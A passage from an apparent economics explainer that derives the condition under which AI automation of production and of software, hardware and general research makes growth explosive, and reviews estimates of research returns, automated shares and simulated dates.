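Similarly, if AI does a share f_H of hardware research tasks, A_S enters the equation for hardware with an exponent of λ_H f_H. This spillover from software to hardware exists even if human chip designers have no use for new algorithms. Computing power Q also enters both equations, which links research to hardware technology and to the output used to buy chips.

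When better technology supplies additional researchers, λ determines how much they add to technological progress. Whether growth explodes therefore depends on the returns to research, r = λ/β, whereas it depended only on β when the number of researchers was set outside the model.

In goods production, ordinary capital such as buildings and vehicles keeps its exponent α, and AI takes over a share f_Y of the work that people used to do:

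Y = A K^α (N^(f_Y) L^(1−f_Y))^(1−α)

### Deriving the condition

Assume for now that the number of people in every activity is constant, so that only AI labour and ordinary capital can grow. If AI labour grows at the rate c, research input in each sector grows at f times c, and technology grows at r times that rate:

g_S = f_S r_S c

g_H = f_H r_H c

g_A = f_A r_A c

Here A is the general technology that raises productivity in the rest of the economy. For output, the production function gives g_Y = g_A + αg_Y + (1−α)f_Y c, because ordinary capital grows at the same rate as output. Solving for g_Y gives

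g_Y = f_Y c + f_A r_A c/(1−α)

Since c is the sum of g_Y, g_H and g_S, adding them up and collecting the terms in c gives

c = [f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/(1−α)] c

The expression in brackets is the loop gain. If AI labour becomes 1 percent larger and stays that way, the resulting changes in output and technology eventually add this many percent to it again. Growth explodes when

f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/(1−α) > 1

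These few lines show only where the balanced growth path disappears. The matrix result for research networks supplies the rest of the proof.

For an example, let r_S be 1, r_H be 5, and both r_A and α be one third, values in the range of those mentioned earlier. If AI does 5 percent of the work in goods production, 30 percent in software research, 8 percent in hardware research and 10 percent in general research, the loop gain is

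0.05 + 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.80

Raising the automated share of hardware research from 8 to 13 percent would increase the loop gain to 1.05, and growth would become explosive even though people still did most of the work in every sector.

As in the two-stock model, the saving rate affects only the date of an explosion. The same is true of the number of researchers and the fraction of chips that a country uses for research, as long as these stay constant.

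### What the four terms mean

The term f_Y represents AI systems producing goods and services, with part of the proceeds spent on more chips. AI labour has an exponent of only (1−α)f_Y in production, but higher output also leads to more ordinary capital. This multiplies the effect by 1/(1−α), which cancels the factor 1−α and leaves f_Y.

The term f_S r_S represents AI systems improving software, so that the same chips can do more work. The term f_H r_H represents AI systems improving chip designs, so that the same spending buys more computing power. Both kinds of feedback can operate even if the economy as a whole doesn't grow.

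The last term covers all other research. A better crop or a cheaper way to build houses doesn't improve AI directly, but it raises output, and part of the extra output buys chips. Since f_A r_A/(1−α) equals f_A λ_A/((1−α)β_A), this term is the loop gain between ideas and capital from the two-stock model, except that AI labour does the research that capital did in that model.

The terms add because all four loops pass through the same stock of AI labour. In the earlier example of software and hardware without automation, an improvement had to go from one sector to the other and back, so the strengths of the two steps multiplied. With automation, a 1 percent improvement in either technology gives 1 percent more AI labour, which works in both sectors. If f_S r_S and f_H r_H are each 0.6, that increase eventually adds another 0.6 percent to AI labour through software and 0.6 percent through hardware.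 The loop gain is therefore 1.2, although neither kind of feedback could cause an explosion by itself.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues on their paper, describes the threshold as increasing returns, meaning that a dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. Any profitable investment does this, so the comparison makes more sense in percentages. An explosion requires that 1 percent more AI labour eventually produce more than another 1 percent.

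Automating hardware research counts toward the condition even if the research isn't aimed at AI, as long as the better manufacturing processes or circuit designs also make computing cheaper for AI. Engineers first developed graphics processors for video games, for example, and the same kind of chip now runs AI systems. If only half of each percentage improvement carries over to AI, the hardware term is half as large.

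This loop is also older than modern AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. AI could be different because of how much of the work it does. If r_H = 5 and software tools did 2 percent of hardware research, their term would be only 0.1, but at 20 percent it would be enough for an explosion by itself.

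Cunningham and colleagues derive another condition in the form of a sum. In their model, output is spent on training compute and data as well as on chips used in research, and the feedback comes from the capability of AI systems instead of the amount of AI labour. In one of their loops, more capable AI raises output, higher output funds larger training runs, and larger training runs make AI more capable, without any improvement in algorithms. They also point out that "output" can mean the revenue of a single AI company. The economic loop can then operate inside that company, which can buy more chips as its sales grow, long before AI visibly affects national income.

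### The software-only loop

Building chip factories takes years, whereas a company can put better software to work on its existing chips almost at once. Many researchers therefore ask whether software could cause an explosion alone. With the number and quality of chips fixed, AI labour grows only as fast as software, so c = g_S and the loop gain is f_S r_S. If AI does all of the research, growth explodes when

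r_S > 1

This is Ord's condition for machines that improve their own software. If AI does only 80 percent of the research and the number of people doing the rest is constant, r_S has to be above 1.25.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with AI researchers that write papers. At the start, the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, software is efficient enough to run two researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps rising.

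Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, so the second takes three. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the number of researchers doubles each time, so the outcome depends on whether the work per doubling grows by more or less than a factor of two.

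Eth and Davidson define r_S as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r_S) times as much research as the one before, which is exactly twice as much when r_S is one. In the example, r_S is about 0.63 when progress slows down and 1.7 when it explodes.

Duplicated work brings growth closer to exponential but does not change the threshold for explosive growth. With r_S = 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the previous one if λ_S = 1, and 79 percent as long if λ_S = 0.5. If the first doubling takes a month, software becomes infinite after 2.7 months with λ_S = 1 and after 4.8 months with λ_S = 0.5.

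Progress can be fast even below the threshold. If the first doubling takes a month and r_S is 0.7, Eth and Davidson calculate that the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in less than a year, then much more slowly. Automation can therefore bring a large one-time speed-up without self-sustaining acceleration.

Tadepalli also holds chips constant, arguing that computing power is unlikely to grow fast enough to be part of the loop over such short periods. The condition for an explosion in that model has two parts. First, r_S must be greater than 1, with software measured by the amount of AI labour per chip. Second, because Tadepalli's tasks are complements, the share of tasks that AI can do must rise fast enough.

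The condition r_S > 1 accounts for only one of the obstacles Chan and colleagues list, diminishing returns. They also mention shortages of data and of computing power for experiments, tasks that are hard to automate, and work that takes time, such as long training runs.

A software explosion also might not reach the rest of the economy. In the model with θ = 1, output becomes infinite along with AI labour if f_Y > 0. Cunningham and colleagues, however, distinguish the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise output. If better algorithms add less and less to the broad abilities, for example because the necessary data are scarce, software progress can accelerate while output growth does not.

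### Three loops for building AI

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology or increases the number of chips produced. Forethought expects AI to take over the work in this order. Software research is entirely digital, and AI companies have direct access to the data they need to automate it. Chip research involves more varied tasks, depends on knowledge that specialists pass on in person, and requires physical tests of many results. Making chips also requires robots that can mine materials, build factories and run them.

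| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training new systems: months | About 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | Research on computing hardware | Refitting factories and making new chips: many months | About 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Building new factories: years | About 10^5-fold |

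The last column gives Forethought's very rough estimates of how much each loop could multiply effective computing power before reaching physical limits. The figure for chip production assumes that all the energy comes from the Earth.

The software and chip technology loops correspond to f_S r_S and f_H r_H. Chip production is part of f_Y because the model of Davidson and colleagues uses the same production function for chips and all other goods. This may understate the strength of the chip production loop. A chip industry that ran entirely on AI and robots and made all its own equipment could reproduce itself, so its loop gain would be one even if people still did most of the work in hospitals and restaurants.

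Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) compares the strength of the loops and adds their r values to determine whether a combination would accelerate. Adding the values agrees with the formula when AI does all of the work. For chip production, Forethought argues that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so r is one, and any improvement in robot technology raises r above one. Forethought puts the probability that a loop would sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production.

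Forethought's estimate for software and chip technology together is 75 percent. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough would be about 83 percent, before counting cases in which only their sum exceeds one. The lower figure makes sense if the same uncertainties affect both loops. For example, if extra intelligence helps little with research, every loop is weaker. These probabilities are judgments in what Forethought calls a rough research note, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

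Because the terms add, a software loop that is too weak to produce explosive growth alone may do so with a little hardware automation. With r_S = 0.8 and fully automated software research, the software term is 0.8. If r_H is 5, automating slightly more than 4 percent of hardware research raises the sum above 1. The explosion would be slower than one driven by software alone, since part of each round of improvement would wait for new chips.

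The distinction between kinds of research also helps explain why economists differ in emphasis. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would robustly raise growth, whereas automating research alone might not transform the economy. As in the two-stock model, fully automated research falls short of the threshold if all research has the low returns of the overall economy. It can pass the threshold if hardware, which has much higher returns, is modeled as a separate sector.

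### Fixed factors

Some inputs can't grow with output, however much AI labour there is. Suppose that land has an exponent of μ in goods production and that this comes out of labour's exponent, which falls from 1−α to 1−α−μ. The growth of output becomes

g_Y = (1 − μ/(1−α)) f_Y c + f_A r_A c/(1−α)

Land thus reduces the goods term in the explosion condition from f_Y to (1 − μ/(1−α))f_Y. With α = 1/3 and μ = 0.05, fully automated goods production contributes 0.925 instead of 1. Without better technology, AI labour and capital can no longer reproduce themselves at a constant rate, because each new chip factory leaves less land for the next.

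The shortfall is small, so the research terms can make up for it. If AI does all the work in goods production, multiplying the explosion condition by 1−α and cancelling terms leaves

f_A r_A + (1−α)(f_S r_S + f_H r_H) > μ

With general research alone, this condition becomes f_A r_A > μ, as in the two-stock model. If that research is also fully automated, the condition becomes λ/β > μ, which is Kremer's condition for early human history, except that AI labour replaces population as the input that grows with output. Land therefore matters much more to an economy whose technology has stopped improving than to one in which machines do research.

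Research can have fixed factors too. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, divide the inputs to AI research into cognitive work and computing power for experiments. Let x be the exponent on experiments. If chips are fixed, better software increases only the cognitive work, and in the Cobb-Douglas case the software-only condition becomes

(1−x) r_S > 1

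At x = 0.4, r_S must be above 1.67 instead of 1. Unlike land, chips are fixed in supply only for a time. Over a longer period, the economy can use higher output and better hardware to run more experiments, which weakens this obstacle.

### Growth just below the threshold

If the number of people also grows, it adds a constant to the equation for AI labour:

c = Gc + b

where G is the loop gain and b is the growth in AI labour that comes from having more workers and researchers. The solution is c = b/(1−G). Raising G from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the factor 1/(1−G), and raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it again.

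Suppose that in the example above, the number of people in every activity grows by 1 percent a year, and only the share of hardware research that AI does varies. With no automation in any sector, output would grow by 1.5 percent a year.

| Automated share of hardware research | Loop gain | Long-run growth of output per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 2.6% |
| 4% | 0.60 | 3.1% |
| 8% | 0.80 | 4.8% |
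| 10% | 0.90 | 8.0% |
| 11% | 0.95 | 14.5% |
| 12% | 1.00 | No constant rate |

Automating the first 4 percent of hardware research adds half a percentage point to long-run growth, and automating the next 4 percent adds 1.6 points. Once another 4 percent is automated, growth no longer settles at a constant rate. Davidson and colleagues call the effect of automation on growth "highly convex". In their own calibration, with equal automation in all sectors, automating 8 percent of tasks doubles long-run growth, and automating 13 percent makes it explosive.

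A small effect from early automation is therefore weak evidence that later automation will also have a small effect. Growth near the threshold is also very hard to predict. If the loop gain is 0.9 ± 0.05, the multiplier 1/(1−G) could be anywhere from about 7 to 20, and with a slightly larger margin of error, the range would include explosive growth.

As in the example with two research sectors, an economy just below the threshold approaches its long-run growth rate slowly. Davidson and colleagues note that an economy just above the threshold may take many decades to reach infinite output. Growth would therefore look much the same for years whether the loop gain stopped at 0.98 or rose to 1.02.

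## Estimated thresholds and dates

Since growth data alone may not show which side of the threshold an economy is on, economists can estimate each part of the loop gain separately. For each research sector, they need the returns to research, r, and the share of the work that AI does. Economists have usable estimates of r for chips and for the whole economy, weaker ones for AI software, and hardly any direct evidence on the automated shares.

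### Measuring returns to research

On a balanced growth path, r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research input. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used this method in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured research input as research spending divided by the wages of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

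The research effort behind Moore's law grew 18-fold, or roughly 7 percent a year, so r for chips is 35/7, or 5. For the whole economy, r is 0.32, which corresponds to the β of about 3.1 used earlier.

The ratio equals r only if technology grows at a steady rate. Cunningham and colleagues derive the general relation from the ideas production function:

growth rate of g_A = λg_R − βg_A

The left-hand side is zero on a balanced growth path but not when research effort has just started growing faster. Suppose λ and β are both one, and effort and technology have long grown at 20 percent a year. If the growth rate of effort jumps to 100 percent, technology speeds up only gradually and grows at an average rate of 41 percent over the next two years. An estimate of r based on those two years would be 0.41, although the true value is one. This matters for AI because the staff of the leading companies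 has grown very quickly since late 2022.

### Returns to software research

Software rarely comes with good records of both effort and progress. Computer chess is an exception, since anyone can measure a new program's strength by playing it against older ones. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r at about one for chess engines, computer vision and other kinds of software. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises their results and stresses how scarce such data are.

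Later estimates deal with large language models directly. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives a range of 1.2 to 1.8, but warns that the debate rests on weak data and assumptions. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) adjusts the historical evidence for limited computing power and for AI becoming smarter as well as cheaper to run. Its median estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and it gives about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate once AI research is fully automated.

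Two estimates of r from 2026 are close to one. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes r exactly one. Tadepalli measures efficiency mainly by the computing power needed to run a model, not to train it. This is closer to what the explosion condition requires, because AI labour depends on how many copies of an AI system the chips can run. The main evidence is that the computing power needed to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, falls by a factor of 3.2 a year, or at a rate of 1.17 on a natural logarithmic scale. Combining this with three estimates based on training gives a rate of 0.92. The staff of AI companies grows at about 0.85 to 0.88 a year on the same scale, so r is slightly below 1.1.

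This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because r depends on how algorithmic progress and research effort are measured. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the entire process of building a model. If research effort triples every year, these figures imply values of r from 0.37 to 2.1. If effort is measured by staff alone, and staff doubles each year while efficiency triples, r is 1.6. But companies also use far more chips for experiments than before. Suppose salaries make up a third of research costs and experiments the rest, and the computing power for experiments grows 3.3-fold a year. Weighting each input's growth by its share of costs then gives a 2.8-fold annual increase in effort, which lowers r to 1.07.

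A more serious problem is that software and computing power grew together throughout the period used for the estimates, as Chan and colleagues point out. Some apparent software progress may come from more chips, or depend on having them, which would bias r upwards.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which the capability of an AI model is

C = min(A, T) · T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Researchers usually calculate software progress by dividing C by T. If A is already larger than T, this gives T, so all the measured "software progress" is growth in computing power. With a fixed number of chips, better algorithms would add nothing, however high the measured r was. Real algorithms are not this extreme, but Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that progress has been much faster at large scales than at small ones. Epoch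 AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the measured progress may come from better data instead of better algorithms.

Some estimates may also be too low. Epoch AI considers part of the earlier work overly conservative, and the surge in staff may have depressed the measured ratio, as in the example above. It seems reasonable to treat r_S as about one, with a real possibility that it is half or twice that. The estimates come from years when research input grew two- or threefold a year. Nobody has observed a field in which it grew by several orders of magnitude in a short time, as it would in a software explosion.

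### The thresholds

Davidson and colleagues put estimates of this kind into the explosion condition. With r_S = 1, r_H = 5, r_A = 0.32, α = 0.4 and θ = 1, the condition becomes

f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A > 1

If AI does the same share of the work in several sectors and none in the others, the threshold is one divided by the sum of the coefficients for the automated sectors. The first four rows of the table give the paper's thresholds, and the last three show how much those thresholds depend on hardware.

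| Where AI does part of the work | Sum of coefficients | Threshold share |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 7.53 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | 100% |
| All sectors, but with r_H = 1 | 3.53 | 28% |
| All sectors except hardware research | 2.53 | 39% |
| Goods production and general research only | 1.53 | 65% |

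Hardware research provides two thirds of the loop gain when automation is equal everywhere, so the threshold would triple without it. If future chip research had only half its historical returns, the threshold would be 20 percent instead of 13 percent. Returns could fall that far well before chips reach a physical limit, since r_H measures how quickly improvement gets harder.

The much-debated value of r_S hardly affects the threshold for equal automation, which falls only from 14 to 10 percent as r_S rises from 0.4 to 3.6, the full range given by Davidson and Houlden. The threshold for a software-only explosion depends much more on r_S. AI has to do 83 percent of software research if r_S is 1.2, and 56 percent if it is 1.8.

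Using 5 for r_H also assumes that transistors per chip are a good measure of computing power per dollar, which is the quantity used in the model. The two have historically risen together, but a chip with twice as many transistors can cost more to make, and an AI system may be unable to use all of them efficiently.

### Simulated dates

Turning thresholds into dates also requires knowing how fast technology is growing at the start. Davidson and colleagues base their simulation on recent trends in AI progress. They raise the automated shares once, at the start, and then hold them fixed. The table shows how long output takes to become infinite and the loop gain implied by the formula above.

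| Automation at the start | Loop gain | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | About 16 |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | About 9 |
| 100% in software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | About 6 |

(The main text of the paper swaps the first two dates, but the note to its figure has them right. More automation in every sector must bring the singularity closer.)

The last case reaches infinity first even though its loop gain is lower than in the case above it. A likely reason is that software is already improving very quickly. Once AI does all the software research, research input grows as fast as AI labour, whose growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of computing power and software. Research input therefore grows faster than software, and with r_S = 1 progress speeds up at once. When AI does only a fifth of the research, most of the growth in AI labour does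 not reach software research. Software progress may slow down at first, while the feedback through better chips builds up.

Small changes in the parameters can remove the singularity. Lowering r_H from 5 to 4 reduces the loop gain at 15 percent automation to 0.98, below the threshold of 1, so the singularity that would have occurred in 16 years never happens. The case with full software automation is less sensitive to hardware but more sensitive to r_S. The 5 percent automation in other sectors adds 0.33 to the loop gain, so software must contribute the remaining 0.67. An r_S of 0.6, which is well within the range of the estimates, would be too low.

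Davidson and colleagues describe the simulation as simple, and it relies on unrealistic investment rates. It also keeps the share of output spent on chips constant, whereas recent trends owe a lot to companies raising that share. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. If computing power per dollar improves by 35 percent a year, spending has to grow about 2.4-fold a year to account for the rest. Spending that starts at 1 percent of world output and grows this fast would exceed all of world output in a little over five years. These trends can set the starting speed of a simulation, but they can't continue until the singularity unless the feedback replaces rising investment as the source of growth.

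The sudden jump in automation also makes the dates hard to apply to the real world, because the simulation counts time from the point when AI has taken over all of software research and doesn't predict when that will happen. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Forecasts from METR's 2025 pilot study, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, were more cautious about the consequences. The median chance that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029 was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among forecasters with strong track records. These forecasts predate most of the evidence below.

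### How one could observe the automated share

In the model, f is the percentage by which research input rises when AI labour rises by 1 percent and nothing else changes. A company could measure f directly by giving randomly chosen research teams 10 percent more computing power for AI agents. If their research output rose as much as it would with 2 percent more of every input, f would be about 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues suggest experiments that vary teams' labour and computing power. They also suggest a cheaper method, which is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

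Research spending offers an indirect way to estimate f. If the last dollar spent on AI agents produced more research than the last dollar spent on salaries, a company could gain by moving money from salaries to agents until the two produced the same amount. At that point, each input's share of total research costs equals its exponent in the research function, so if a company spends 20 percent of its research budget on AI labour, f is 0.2. Companies may not have found the best division yet, but their spending reflects what they believe AI labour contributes.

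AI companies don't publish the necessary breakdown. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closest. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day, at the prices outside customers pay. If a researcher costs $4,000 per working day, or $1 million a year, agents would account for roughly 38 percent of the combined cost of the researcher and agents. If running the agents costs OpenAI only a quarter of the list price, their share would fall to about 13 percent.

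The total should also include the computing power used for experiments. An older estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If experiments cost $8,000 for every $4,000 of pay, the agents' share is 17 percent at list prices and 5 percent at a quarter of list prices. Across these calculations, f_S ranges from 5 to 38 percent, which would add 0.05 to 0.38 to the loop gain.

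Such figures go out of date within weeks. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (2026), found that usage at list prices had recently been doubling about once a month. This agrees with OpenAI's statement in July that the share of research computing power used for coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, or doubled about every 27 days. Since no share can exceed 100 percent, it must have been below 1 percent initially. When usage grows this quickly, a company has probably not settled on the best mix of agents and people, so its current spending may be a poor guide to f.

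### Why a success rate is not an automated share

OpenAI also estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Using 0.46 as f_S in the explosion condition would be a mistake.

The success rate covers only the tasks that researchers delegate to agents. If they delegate a fifth of their work and agents complete 46 percent of it, agents complete only about 9 percent of all the work. The success rate can also fall while automation increases. Suppose researchers at first delegate the easiest 10 percent of their work, and agents succeed at 80 percent of it. If they later delegate half of their work and agents succeed at 46 percent of it, the share of all work that agents complete rises from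 8 to 23 percent. OpenAI's mix of delegated tasks did change, so better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the improvement.

Tasks also differ in importance. The automated share weights each task by its exponent in the research function, and these weights cannot be inferred from a count of tasks. Choosing a good research question may take an hour and matter more than a week of monitoring training runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a success rate of 79 percent for such monitoring but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' judgment. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said agents had helped produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

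Working time is no better as a measure of f, because much of the agents' time may go to attempts that fail or to work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, which would make up 85 percent of the labour if an hour of an agent's time counted as much as an hour of a person's.

Anthropic's index is closer to f because it covers all of the company's AI research and development, not only delegated tasks, and weights tasks by the time people would need to do them. The Rundown AI reports that, by this measure, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task under human supervision, so people still did some of that 26 percent. Some of the ratings also came from Claude itself. Taken at face value as f_S, the figure adds 0.26 to the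 loop gain, and AI would then have to do about 11 percent of the work in each of the other three sectors for growth to explode.

All these measures concern research at AI companies, mainly on software. No comparable measures exist for hardware research, which has five times as much weight in the condition, so an error of 4 percentage points in f_H matters as much as an error of 20 points in f_S. Even a perfect measurement of software research would therefore leave the economy's distance from the threshold uncertain.

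### Signs of acceleration

Another approach is to measure whether progress has sped up. METR found that Anthropic's recent progress on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times as fast as its historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the difference. This is good evidence that automation is already speeding up progress, though METR ran no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

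In August 2026, METR's note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* examined public records of progress on seven optimisation problems, including chess engines, image recognition and the training of a small language model. AI had contributed to the records for two of the problems, but progress had not clearly accelerated on any of the seven, whereas the discovery of mathematical results and software vulnerabilities had. Public competitions may lag behind AI companies' private work, and some of these problems may have little room left for improvement.

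Neither result determines the loop gain, because a doubling of speed can be the one-time effect of more automation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the software feedback is without using f. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Making algorithms 1 percent more efficient raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. With r = 1 and a fixed number of chips, progress sustains its own acceleration only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

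Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's staff more recently estimated that AI made them four times as productive. If all of that gain came from the 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent, and the loop gain is about 0.56. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, however. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which imply a loop gain of only 0.14 to 0.28. The loop gain would reach the threshold if the same 16 points had made researchers nearly twelve times as productive.

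This result also depends on r, which is uncertain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and research effort threefold, r is 2.1, and the fourfold productivity gain would put the loop gain at about 1.2. So these data don't establish that the software loop is below the threshold, but putting it above requires optimistic values for both r and the productivity gain. Cunningham and colleagues also think that each new point of capability now helps research more than earlier ones did, so an average over the whole period may understate the current feedback.

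### Whether past automation fits so low a threshold

People automated much of farming, weaving and transport long before modern AI, and growth didn't explode. The 13 percent threshold is low mainly because chips and software improve so readily. Steam engines and tractors improved through general engineering, where returns were probably closer to those of the whole economy, so the last row of the threshold table is a better guide for them. For growth to explode, they would have had to do about 65 percent of the work in both goods production and research, and they did very little research.

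Past automation also raised capital's share of income, at least in Zeira's model, where α equals the automated share. Raising α from 0.4 to 0.5 strengthens the feedback through general research, but it lowers the threshold for equal automation only slightly, from 13.3 to 13.1 percent.

Computers are a harder test. They have improved for half a century at the historical rate on which r_H = 5 is based, and people use them in every sector, including chip design. In Davidson and colleagues' calibration, automating 8 percent of tasks in every sector is enough to double long-run growth. If computers had automated that share of tasks by 2020, growth should have been rising toward double its earlier rate, but US growth was no faster than before.

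The model could still be right if computers have taken over much less than 8 percent of research, if new tasks for people have offset automation, or if growth has been slow to approach its new long-run rate. Slower growth in the number of researchers could also have hidden part of the effect. But each of these explanations could also apply to AI, which would make a low threshold less alarming in practice.

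Past automation may also have made the estimate of r_H too high. Bloom and colleagues converted all research spending into researchers at the going wage. But some of the money bought computers, whose price fell rapidly, so the true research input grew faster than their measure. Suppose computers did 10 percent of chip research and their power grew by 35 percent a year, while the other inputs grew by 7 percent. Research input would then have grown by 9.8 percent a year, and r_H would be 3.6 instead of 5. The threshold for equal automation would rise from 13 to 16 percent, and the simulated economy with 15 percent automation would no longer explode.

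## When tasks cannot replace one another

All the thresholds so far assume that θ = 1. If tasks are complements (θ < 1), the ones that AI can't do increasingly limit growth as AI labour grows. Growth can still explode, but only if AI also keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough.

### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967, the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth often end up with a smaller share of the economy, as happened to farming and, in many countries, to manufacturing. Industries that improve slowly, including many services, account for a growing share of total spending, so they increasingly determine how fast the economy grows. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

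When the elasticity of substitution, θ, is low, spending shifts away from goods that become relatively cheaper. Suppose θ is 0.5 and the price of food falls to a quarter of its previous level relative to services. People then buy only twice as much food relative to services, so the ratio of food spending to services spending falls by half.

In an example with θ = 0.5, two sectors start with equal shares of spending, and productivity grows by 10 percent a year in the first and not at all in the second. Output initially grows by 5 percent a year. After 50 years, the first sector's share of spending has fallen to about 8 percent, and output grows by only 0.8 percent a year. Total output never exceeds four times its starting level, however long the first sector keeps improving.

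### The ceiling on effective labour

The same arithmetic limits what AI can add if the automated share f is fixed. Suppose all tasks are equally important. N units of AI labour provide N/f units for each automated task, and L people provide L/(1−f) for each of the others. Together they supply effective labour of

E = [f (N/f)^((θ−1)/θ) + (1−f)(L/(1−f))^((θ−1)/θ)]^(θ/(θ−1))

With θ below one, the exponent (θ−1)/θ is negative, so the first term in the brackets shrinks to zero as N grows. Even unlimited AI labour therefore raises effective labour only to

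L(1−f)^(−1/(1−θ))

For θ = 0.5, the ceiling is 4L when f is 0.5 and 100L when f is 0.9. At this value of θ, tasks behave like the steps of a project that a team does one after another. If AI does nine of ten equally long steps instantly, the project takes a tenth as long. The whole team can also work on the remaining step, which makes that step ten times faster, so the two effects together give a factor of 100.

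With f = 0.5, a small amount of AI labour brings effective labour close to the ceiling. One unit per person doubles effective labour, ten units raise it 3.6-fold and a hundred units raise it 3.96-fold. With f = 0.9, reaching 92 times the original level takes about 1,000 units per person.

If research works this way and the number of researchers is constant, research input R also has a ceiling. As R approaches this ceiling, progress slows as it does with a fixed number of researchers, so no β above zero allows a singularity. The only exception is a network of sectors whose spillovers are strong enough to cause an explosion without automation.

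Technology can still advance very far. A lasting hundredfold increase in research input eventually makes technology 100^r times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. This factor is about 4.4 with the economy-wide r of 0.32, and 100 with r = 1, roughly the estimate for AI software. With r = 5, the estimate for chips, it would be ten billion, so physical limits would probably stop progress first.

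### Growth from steady automation

The ceiling rises if AI takes over more tasks. Aghion and colleagues consider an economy that automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If θ is 0.5 and this fraction is 1 percent, the ceiling rises by about 2 percent a year. Output eventually grows at the same rate, even without other technological progress.

In the simulation, machines end up doing almost every task, but capital's share of income levels off at around one third. Each newly automated task adds to capital's share, while tasks automated earlier become cheaper and account for a smaller share of income. People do a vanishing fraction of the tasks but still earn about two thirds of all income, because their tasks are essential and expensive.

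For θ = 0.5, their formula for capital's long-run share of income is (g + δ)/s, where g is the growth rate of output, δ depreciation and s the saving rate. With 2 percent growth, 5 percent depreciation and a saving rate of 21 percent, the share is one third. The formula holds only if automation is not too fast. In the same example, if each unit of capital would produce one unit of output a year under full automation, capital can't grow by more than 16 percent a year. If people automated more than 8 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the ceiling on output would rise faster than capital could grow. Capital would then become the scarce input, and its share of income would approach 100 percent.

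Steady automation of research can sustain technological growth without population growth. If 1 percent of the remaining research tasks are automated each year, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With θ = 0.5, effective research input grows by 2 percent a year and technology by 2r percent, which is 0.64 percent with the economy-wide r. The growth rate stays constant rather than exploding.

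Output growth can also accelerate. In a second simulation, Aghion and colleagues let technology improve by 2 percent a year at all tasks and choose a pace of automation that keeps capital's share constant. The growth rate then rises until automation stops.

### How fast automation has to advance

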